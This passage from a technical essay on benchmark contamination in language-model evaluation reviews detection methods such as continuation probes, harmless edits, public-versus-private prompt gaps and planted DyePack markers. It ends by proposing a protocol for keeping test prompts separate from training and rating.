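| GPQA, graduate-level science | 34.6% | 59.2 | 32.8 | about 50% |

On GPQA, ERNIE correctly answered about 76% of the questions it reproduced and 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test, so the leak could account for ERNIE's entire lead. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE did almost as well on the questions it hadn't reproduced as on those it had. Either it could have answered nearly all the questions without having seen them, or it had also seen the ones it didn't reproduce.

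These three benchmarks account for about 9 of the 16.6 points that the Anti-Hack correction subtracts from ERNIE's average. For the same three benchmarks, the clean-subset scores would lower the average by less than one point. ERNIE originally led the next model by about five points, so its rank depends heavily on which correction is more accurate.

Strict matching can also make the correction too small. HumanEval+ uses the HumanEval problems with more thorough checks, and its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ prompts but few of the solutions, so only 6.1% of the items counted as leaked. The correction lowered its score only from 84.8 to 78.7, although its training data evidently included nearly all the problems.

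This correction has no direct equivalent for win rates. Marking an exam answer wrong lowers only one model's score, but counting a leaked prompt as a loss in a preference benchmark also gives the rival a win that it may not have earned. In a Bradley-Terry fit, that win also shifts other models' ratings. In the earlier example, 90 of 300 prompts leaked and the model would have won 45% of comparisons without the leak. Counting all 90 as losses would give it a win rate of 31.5%, which is 13.5 points too low. If both models had seen the prompts, each would have to lose to the other, which is impossible. Dropping the leaked prompts is more sensible, though the result has the weaknesses of any clean-subset score.

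### Rules that the model was never given

Continuation works best on base models, but companies often offer access only to a finished chatbot, which stops after its answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeated an earlier probe designed for finished models. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out on a computer, uses tests that the model can't read to grade its work. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for this task, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, which aren't in the actual instructions.

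Conventional vocal ranges are in any harmony textbook, so the model could have guessed them in this case. The comparison with its predecessor is stronger evidence. While solving 63 tasks normally, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated hidden rules on nine and Kimi-K3 on one. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 and 6 out of 66. These figures suggest leakage but don't measure it, because a judge model did the counting and a more capable model may also be better at guessing the rules.

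### Changes that should not matter

A tester can also edit a benchmark without changing the skill it measures. If a model's score falls, the model may have been relying on familiar wording. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, tried this on Skywork-Reward-V2, the second series of Skywork reward models. Its 8-billion-parameter flagship had beaten the previous best scores on a set of reward-model benchmarks, some by more than ten points, and the developers had not released the training data.

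Wang used JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can pick the correct answer from two. In 154 of its items, the prompt ends with an instruction to repeat the chosen letter five times, for example "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. Each answer still stated its chosen letter elsewhere, so the correct answer was still correct.

| Skywork reward model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop, in points |
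|---|---|---|---|
| V2 flagship, Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 26 million pairs | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| First series, original data | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| First series, cleaned data | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

The smaller drops provide a baseline. The team published the first series' original data in September 2024, a month before JudgeBench appeared, so the model built on it was probably not trained on any JudgeBench items. It still lost 5.5 points, so the edit itself evidently lowers scores somewhat, perhaps because the repeated letters make an answer's conclusion easier to find. That leaves about eight points of the flagship's drop, or 12 to 13 items, unexplained.

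With so few items, chance is a serious alternative explanation. The flagship lost a net 21 items, and the otherwise similar Llama model lost a net 7. Wang doesn't report how many verdicts changed in each direction. Suppose the flagship lost 31 items and gained 10, while the Llama model lost 17 and gained 10. The flagship's net loss would then be more than three standard errors from zero, but the gap between the two models would be only about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 2.

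*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that its developers removed every training example that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They also searched prompts and answers for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, used a language model to discard false matches, and found no real contamination. The JudgeBench instruction is longer than 13 words, so the first filter should have removed any example that contained it verbatim. If the filter worked, the flagship's extra sensitivity came from something other than verbatim copies, such as paraphrased copies, training examples in a similar format, or luck.

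The extra training pairs are the obvious thing to check, because they are the only reported difference between the flagship and the smaller Llama version. The developers first discarded these pairs, then reused them with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. Liu and colleagues call the flagship an experimental release and acknowledge that they didn't rigorously check the reused pairs. After Wang's edit, the flagship scored below the version trained without the extra pairs.

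Wang also objected that the developers hadn't shown that their reward models produce better chatbots. The current version of the paper includes such a test. A Llama 3.1 8B chatbot averaged 40.9 over four benchmarks when the 26-million-pair Llama model supplied the rewards, and 34.4 when the better of two older Skywork reward models did. The same V2 model agreed with human judgements 81.2% of the time on an internal test set, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. These results are good evidence that the V2 data is useful, but the paper reports neither test for the flagship.

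Wang concludes only that the flagship is possibly contaminated, and calls the experiment imperfect. That seems about right, because even a firm result would show only that the model depends on JudgeBench's template, which it could have learned from similar training examples without seeing any test items.

Score drops are harder to interpret when the edits are bigger. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks so that a remembered solution no longer fits. In *Benchleaking*'s tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models may have been over-prepared for the original tasks, or the changed tasks may be harder. Testing a model known not to have trained on the originals would help separate the two explanations.

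### Published and unpublished prompts

If the makers of a benchmark publish some of its prompts and keep the rest secret, a model that has trained on the published ones should do better on them than on the others. The 2026 revision of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of this gap. It describes a medical benchmark in which models write free-text advice on cases based on real consultations, and a judge model compares the advice with specialists' ratings of possible actions. The team published 30% of the cases and kept the rest private.

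Wu and colleagues deliberately contaminated two systems. They put the public cases and the experts' recommendations into the prompt of Gemini 3.5 Flash, and they trained MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, with four passes over 330 public examples. Both systems were nearly perfect on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the ordinary models showed this pattern, and across models, public and private scores had a correlation of 0.95.

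The experiment shows that blatant cheating is visible even when models write free text. It is less informative about mild leaks, because both systems had the recommended actions as well as the cases. A model whose training data included a few of the cases once, without the recommendations, would probably show a far smaller gap, but the team didn't build such a model to measure it.

The dates also make it less surprising that ordinary models showed no signs of leakage. The team published the cases on 16 June 2026 and tested most systems in May and June, so many of the models can't have trained on them.

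Unlike a text match, a gap between a model's scores on published and unpublished prompts indicates an advantage on the published ones however the model gained it, provided the two sets are equally difficult. Assigning prompts to the sets at random makes them equally difficult on average. A model tuned to the test distribution may show no gap, because tuning should raise both scores. A leak may also leave no gap if its benefits spread to similar prompts, as in Wang and Heckel's experiment with halves of a mathematics test.

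Detecting a small gap also takes many prompts. In a preference benchmark with 300 public and 300 private prompts, the difference between two win rates near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. Distinguishing a 5-point gap from chance would take roughly 800 prompts of each kind.

### Markers planted in the test

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives benchmark makers a way to recognise models that trained on their test, much as dye packs hidden among banknotes help banks recognise stolen money. Before releasing a test, its makers add items containing unusual phrases and pair each phrase with a randomly chosen type of answer. A model that trains on the test learns to give that type of answer whenever the phrase appears, while a clean model can match the pairing only by luck.

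The method allows an exact calculation of that luck. Suppose there are B marker phrases and K types of answer. For each phrase, the tester finds the type of answer that the model gives most often, and counts a hit if it is the one assigned to that phrase. A clean model has a 1/K chance of a hit on each phrase, so its chance of at least t hits is

P(hits ≥ t) = Σ C(B, i) · (1/K)^i · (1 − 1/K)^(B − i), summed from i = t to B

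where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B. The calculation holds whatever habits the model has, because the benchmark's makers chose the pairings at random.

One marker isn't enough to show that a model is contaminated, because a clean model will score a hit on a single marker 10% of the time on MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer options. Two of the five clean models in the trial did. With eight markers, every contaminated model scored at least seven hits, which a clean model would do less than once in a million tries.

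Cheng and colleagues also tested the method on 10,000 open-ended instructions from Alpaca's training data. These have no answer letters, so they sorted the answers into ten types by their opening words. Nine types began with a stock phrase such as "I love questions like this!", and the tenth covered everything else. The researchers put markers in a tenth of the examples and trained five chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for one pass over the whole set.

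With six markers, four of the contaminated models scored six hits and Llama-2-7B scored four. No clean model scored more than one. The chance of four or more hits for a clean model is 0.127%, so a tester could flag all five contaminated models with a false-alarm rate no higher than that. Adding markers didn't help with Llama-2-7B, which still scored only four hits out of eight. By the formula, a clean model would match that about 0.5% of the time. (The paper's table prints 5.02%, apparently a misplaced decimal point.)

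The guarantee covers only false accusations. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some contaminated models may go undetected, since a developer might find a way to remove the learned behaviour. Nobody can add markers to a benchmark that is already public, so the method cannot be used on the existing AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard prompts.

### When further training hides the evidence

Many other detection methods look for signs that a model was trained on the test questions, such as an unusually high probability for their exact wording or for its own answers to them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tried ten methods on models that they had contaminated themselves. Training one 7-billion-parameter model on test questions with worked answers raised its average score on six benchmarks by 8.8 points more than training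 on clean data did. Later training made most of the methods that had worked at first much less reliable but preserved most of the gain.

They also found that contaminated reasoning models became more confident on similar questions they hadn't seen. This reduces the difference between seen and unseen questions that such detectors rely on. A negative result from one of these methods is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model's training data was clean. Comparing scores on public and private items might work better, since later training left most of the inflation in place, but only if the gain is larger on the public items.

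### What could work on open-ended prompts

Most of these experiments used tests with correct answers. In AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard, usually only the prompt leaks, so a continuation test would have to look for prompts alone. Reproducing "Write a short poem about autumn" would prove nothing, because anyone might write that, but reproducing a sixty-word request with the original user's spelling mistakes would be convincing evidence. Llama was in effect tested this way by accident when it generated the Magpie Ultra prompts that overlapped with RewardBench. As in that case, a match doesn't identify the source. A model could have learned an Arena-Hard prompt from the published benchmark or from the original Arena traffic.

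Harmless edits work better for testing reward models for leaks than for testing chatbots. A reward-model benchmark has fixed answers and labels, so a tester can change a detail and see whether the model's verdict changes, as Wang did. For a chatbot, the tester has to reword the prompt, collect new answers from both models and have someone judge them. The rewording may favor one model, and the new votes add noise. Since a leaked prompt without an answer probably has a modest effect, a few hundred comparisons could easily be too few to detect it.

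Comparing a model's win rates on public and private prompts is the most practical option for chatbots. It requires only ordinary access to the model, and it works even if the developer paraphrased the leaked prompts or wrote new answers to them. A model that can't have seen the public prompts can again serve as a control.

Markers could work wherever a benchmark publishes answers or labels along with its prompts. Its makers could hide stock openings in the published baseline answers. In a reward-model benchmark, they could add pairs of equally good answers and toss a coin for each marker phrase to decide whether answers containing it are labeled "chosen" or "rejected". A model that hasn't trained on the benchmark would agree with each toss half the time, so with ten phrases it would agree with every toss about once in a thousand times. But many developers take only the prompts and have another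 model answer them, which would keep the markers out of their training data.

None of these methods can identify a training author who only read the test. Suppose the author reads a test prompt about a landlord's deadline and later writes a training example about a tenant's deposit. The model is not trained on the test prompt, so it can't recite the prompt or depend on its wording. The author would have no reason to copy an odd marker phrase, and might notice it and leave it out. If reading the test gave the author a better general idea of what people ask, the model would improve on public and private prompts alike. If the author had read only the public prompts and wrote mainly about their topics, the model could score higher on public prompts than on private ones, but copied prompts could produce the same gap. To tell the two causes apart, an auditor would have to know what the author had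 read before writing.

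## Designs that keep test prompts apart from training and labelling

Once a model is finished, an auditor can rarely establish whether the people who wrote its training data had read the test prompts. A developer can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand who may see the prompts and when.

### Sealed prompts

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's set of about 7,000 prompts for human evaluation and states that "modeling teams did not have access" to them, to prevent accidental contamination or overfitting. Developers who can't read the prompts can't write training examples around them or fix the particular failures they reveal. As stated, though, the rule covers only the modelling teams, so it would not stop an annotator from working on both the training data and the test. It also doesn't prevent tuning to the test distribution. Meta found that tone, structure and length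 heavily influenced its raters, and its developers were already optimising for all of these.

Sealing test prompts also can't protect text that is already public. For a separate comparison of how well models use tools, Meta gathered 2,000 prompts from sources that included the published benchmark GAIA and a collection of chatbot conversations.

The argument for sealing test prompts is mostly common sense. Meta's account of its human evaluation doesn't compare sealed prompts with open ones, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The main drawback is that developers learn that their model lost but not why, so they need a second set of prompts for finding faults.

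Writing test prompts in-house doesn't necessarily keep them from the model's own developers. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a model for businesses, describes about 800 prompts that the company's annotators wrote mostly from scratch. Cohere said it was worried that competitors' models might have trained on existing prompt collections. In describing the evaluation, it doesn't mention keeping the prompts from its own developers, and it used them to test its most promising candidates. If those results helped it choose the final version, the published win rate has the same selection problem as private testing on Arena. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) similarly reports that the model's developers built much of their test suite internally, partly because repeated use of public benchmarks invites overfitting. They designed those tests around weaknesses they had observed in their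 models, so at least some of them probably knew the tests well.

### Fresh prompts

New prompts guard against leaks the developer doesn't know about, which are common even in carefully managed data. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia searched its post-training data for copies, paraphrases and translations of questions from 30 benchmarks. The 20,671 examples it removed made up about 0.09% of the data but matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions and affected 22 of the 30 benchmarks.

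The unreleased queries in RewardBench 2 came from WildChat users who had consented to the collection. Malik and colleagues used classifiers to label the prompts by quality and topic, inspected them by hand, and kept fewer than two-thirds of about 3,000 candidates. The last column below gives the scores of the paper's leading model, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

| What the reward model must do | Prompts | Source | Top model's score |
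|---|---|---|---|
| Spot factual errors | 475 | WildChat users | 84.6 |
| Check a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 160 | WildChat users | 66.3 |
| Recognise correct mathematics | 183 | WildChat users | 77.6 |
| Prefer answers that stay on the question | 495 | WildChat users | 98.4 |
| Judge when to refuse | 450 | CoCoNot, an existing test | 96.7 |
| Treat equally correct answers alike | 102 | The researchers | 81.2 |

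Almost a quarter of the prompts came from a published test, so training sets could already have contained them. The WildChat queries had not been made public, but the company whose chatbot answered them had already received them. Malik and colleagues searched for overlap only with other evaluations, so they could not rule out that a reward model had trained on the prompts.

The new format alone could account for much of the 20-point drop from the first version. A reward model that ranks the chosen answer above a rejected one 90% of the time scores 90% on the original RewardBench. Most RewardBench 2 items have three rejected answers. If the three comparisons were independent, the model would get 0.9³, or 73%, of these items right, a drop of 17 points without any leak. But they aren't fully independent, because an excellent answer tends to beat all its rivals. A model that always ranked the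 right answer first on 80% of items and picked at random on the rest would fall only from 90% to 85%. Harder material lowers scores further, and the average gives the 160 difficult instruction items as much total weight as the 495 easy ones about staying on the question.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, which allow a rough check. Six models trained from the same Tülu model on the Tülu preference data scored 18.5 to 27.2 points lower on the new version. Two trained on the Skywork data, which has a known overlap with the original RewardBench, scored about 21 points lower. If leaked prompts had caused most of the drop, the two Skywork models' scores should have fallen much further than the others. The Tülu data may have overlaps too, so this doesn't rule out a small effect.

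The researchers' comparison of the two versions gives a better hint that developers may have tuned their models to the first. Scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' models than for the researchers' own, which they take as a possible sign of such tuning. But the researchers' own models also had more in common with each other, which could explain the closer agreement.

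Once a test prompt is published, it can no longer be assumed to be new to the models being tested. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), an audio-model benchmark designed to match human ratings, warns that models could overfit to its released items.

### Rewriting old tests

New tests can be expensive. GPQA's 448 expert-written science questions cost more than $120,000, according to Sun and colleagues. Many researchers therefore edit an old test instead and hope that the changes make memorised answers useless. Sun and colleagues tried 20 ways of doing this on up to five tests whose questions have correct answers. They contaminated their ten clean models either mildly, by mixing the original test items into 20,000 other training examples, or intensively, by training on the test alone for three passes.

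They judged each edit by two criteria. Fidelity means that a clean model gets the same questions right before and after the edit. Resistance means that a model gets the same edited questions right whether or not it has trained on the originals. In symbols,

fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D′))

resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D′), R(M*, D′))

where D is the original test, D′ the edited one, M the clean model and M* the same model after training on D. R is the list of right and wrong answers, and H is the share of questions on which two lists differ. If 120 results out of 1,000 change, the score is 0.88. Comparing individual questions matters because a model could get the first two questions right on one version and the last two on the other, and its accuracy would be identical.

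| Change to MMLU | Fidelity | Resistance, mild leak | Resistance, intensive leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translating into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| Combining six kinds of edit | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| Generating new questions about basic facts and ideas | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

Light edits to the test questions barely reduced the advantage from the leak, and heavy edits changed what the test measured. None of the 16 strategies meant to preserve a question's meaning made the test significantly more resistant to the leak on every benchmark. The four strategies that generated new questions did better on both benchmarks where the researchers tried them, but had low fidelity to the original test. One combined edit turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which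 made the original answer wrong.

These experiments did not include a preference benchmark. Sun and colleagues suggest replacing H with a correlation when scores are graded instead of right or wrong. With win probabilities, a correlation could miss the effect of a leak. If a leak raised a model's chance of winning by 10 percentage points on every prompt, the correlation would still be perfect, and the edit would be scored as fully resistant. An evaluator would also have to compare average win rates. Rewording an open-ended request can also change what counts as a good answer, so writing a new prompt is usually better.

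### Who holds a closed test

Keeping a test closed for years extends the protection, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Meta acknowledges in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that nobody outside the company can reproduce its internal safety test scores, and it hid the competitors' names for that reason. Readers can't tell whether the prompts were fair or which companies' models did worse. A developer that holds its own test could also drop unfavourable prompts or repeat the test until it liked the result.

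An independent holder has less reason to do this but still has to send the prompts to the models. For its human evaluation, Cohere obtained GPT answers through OpenAI's interface, and Llama and DeepSeek answers through the hosting company Together AI, so a single round of testing put its prompts on other companies' servers.

The holder can publish a random part of the test, as the NOHARM team did, or release old prompts once new ones have replaced them. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file before testing. When it later releases the file, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the prompts haven't changed, but not to find out who had read them.

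A one-off study largely avoids this conflict because its prompts need to stay secret only until the models have answered and the raters have voted. The researchers can then publish everything.

### A protocol for a small study

Small human comparisons often lack full separation. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of image generation, one of the authors judged the results for 30 prompts. In *DeepResearchGym* (2025), seven co-authors compared 210 pairs of research reports without knowing which system had written which. Hiding the system names reduced one bias, but the raters still knew what the team hoped to show.

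*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) comes closer to separating test prompts from training. Three teams wrote training examples meant to teach a model to reason within an Islamic normative framework, and then each team's leader wrote 50 test prompts. A search found no exact copies of the 150 prompts in the training data, but a manual review found six close paraphrases. The researchers calculated that these could have raised the win rate by at most two percentage points. The inflation formula gives the same limit, 0.04 × (1 − 0.5), for a model that wins at least half of the other comparisons.

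The leaders had also overseen the training data, however, and they rated the answers. For two of the three, 48 and 47 of their 50 test prompts mostly resembled their own team's training prompts more than the other teams'. LIMA could have measured shared priors in much the same way. The leaders may be the best judges of whether an answer fits their framework, but the result doesn't show whether anyone else would prefer the new model.

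A team that wants to know whether its new chatbot beats the old one could separate the roles as follows.

1. The team fixes the training data and chooses the final version of the model. It records the date and a fingerprint of the files, so nothing learned from the test can influence the model.

2. Twenty outsiders then write ten prompts each. The team describes the intended users but shows the writers no training examples, which would steer them towards familiar requests. It also asks them not to get prompts from a chatbot, since the chatbot might repeat its own training data. Team members write another 100 prompts for comparison.

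3. Someone outside the training team holds the prompts and logs who opens them, when and why. A log won't record a conversation over lunch, so the holder also asks everyone to report such contact.

4. The holder searches the fixed training data for copies and paraphrases of the test prompts, and reports any matches.

5. Three raters judge each pair of answers. None of them labelled the training data or wrote prompts.

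6. The holder removes the models' names and shuffles the answers separately for each rater. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this procedure for judge models, with the key to the names stored out of the judges' reach. It also removes formatting that might identify a model, which makes less sense if users will see that formatting. If a model fails to answer, the team should count a loss. Dropping the prompt, as that study does, would help a model that fails on difficult requests.

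7. After the human vote, a judge model unrelated to the source of the training data compares the same answers. Running it on the team's own computers keeps the prompts private, and some of the human votes can serve to calibrate it.

8. The team reports the human and machine results separately, as Weng and colleagues did for 150 pairs of answers, and splits both by who wrote the prompts. It fixes the rule for ties before anyone votes.

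The rating takes 900 judgements, or about 75 hours at five minutes each. Most of the other steps take some time but cost little apart from the writers' fees. An unrelated judge is a useful check, but it can't replace human raters. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) used both to test a system that writes research reports. Its test judges came from outside the family of the model that had supplied the training rewards, and three people also compared 30 pairs of reports. The researchers treat the human result only as a sign of direction, which is sensible because the standard error with 30 pairs is about 9 points.

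Suppose the new chatbot wins 58% of comparisons on the outsiders' prompts and 66% on the team's own. The main result is the 58%, with a 95% range of roughly 51% to 65%. The 8-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so it may be due to chance, or the team may have written about subjects in which the new model really is better. Pooling all 300 prompts would have raised the published figure to almost 61%.

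If the team then reads the lost comparisons and retrains the model, these prompts become development material. The next test needs new ones.

### A disclosure to print

The paper could report the arrangement in a short paragraph:

> We froze the training data and both models on 2 March. Twenty outside writers then wrote 200 test prompts, and our staff wrote 100 more. Nobody who wrote or labelled training data rated the answers. One engineer opened the outside prompts on 11 March to repair a file. Two of the outside prompts closely paraphrase training examples; removing them changes the win rate by less than one point. Raters preferred the new model in 58% of comparisons on outside prompts and 66% on staff prompts, counting ties as half. An unrelated judge model gave 61% and 65%. We have released the prompts, answers and votes.

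The sentence about the engineer lets readers see that the contact came after training ended, though including it may look embarrassing. LIMA's footnote about "significant contact" would have been far more useful if it had given the date and the number of prompts discussed.
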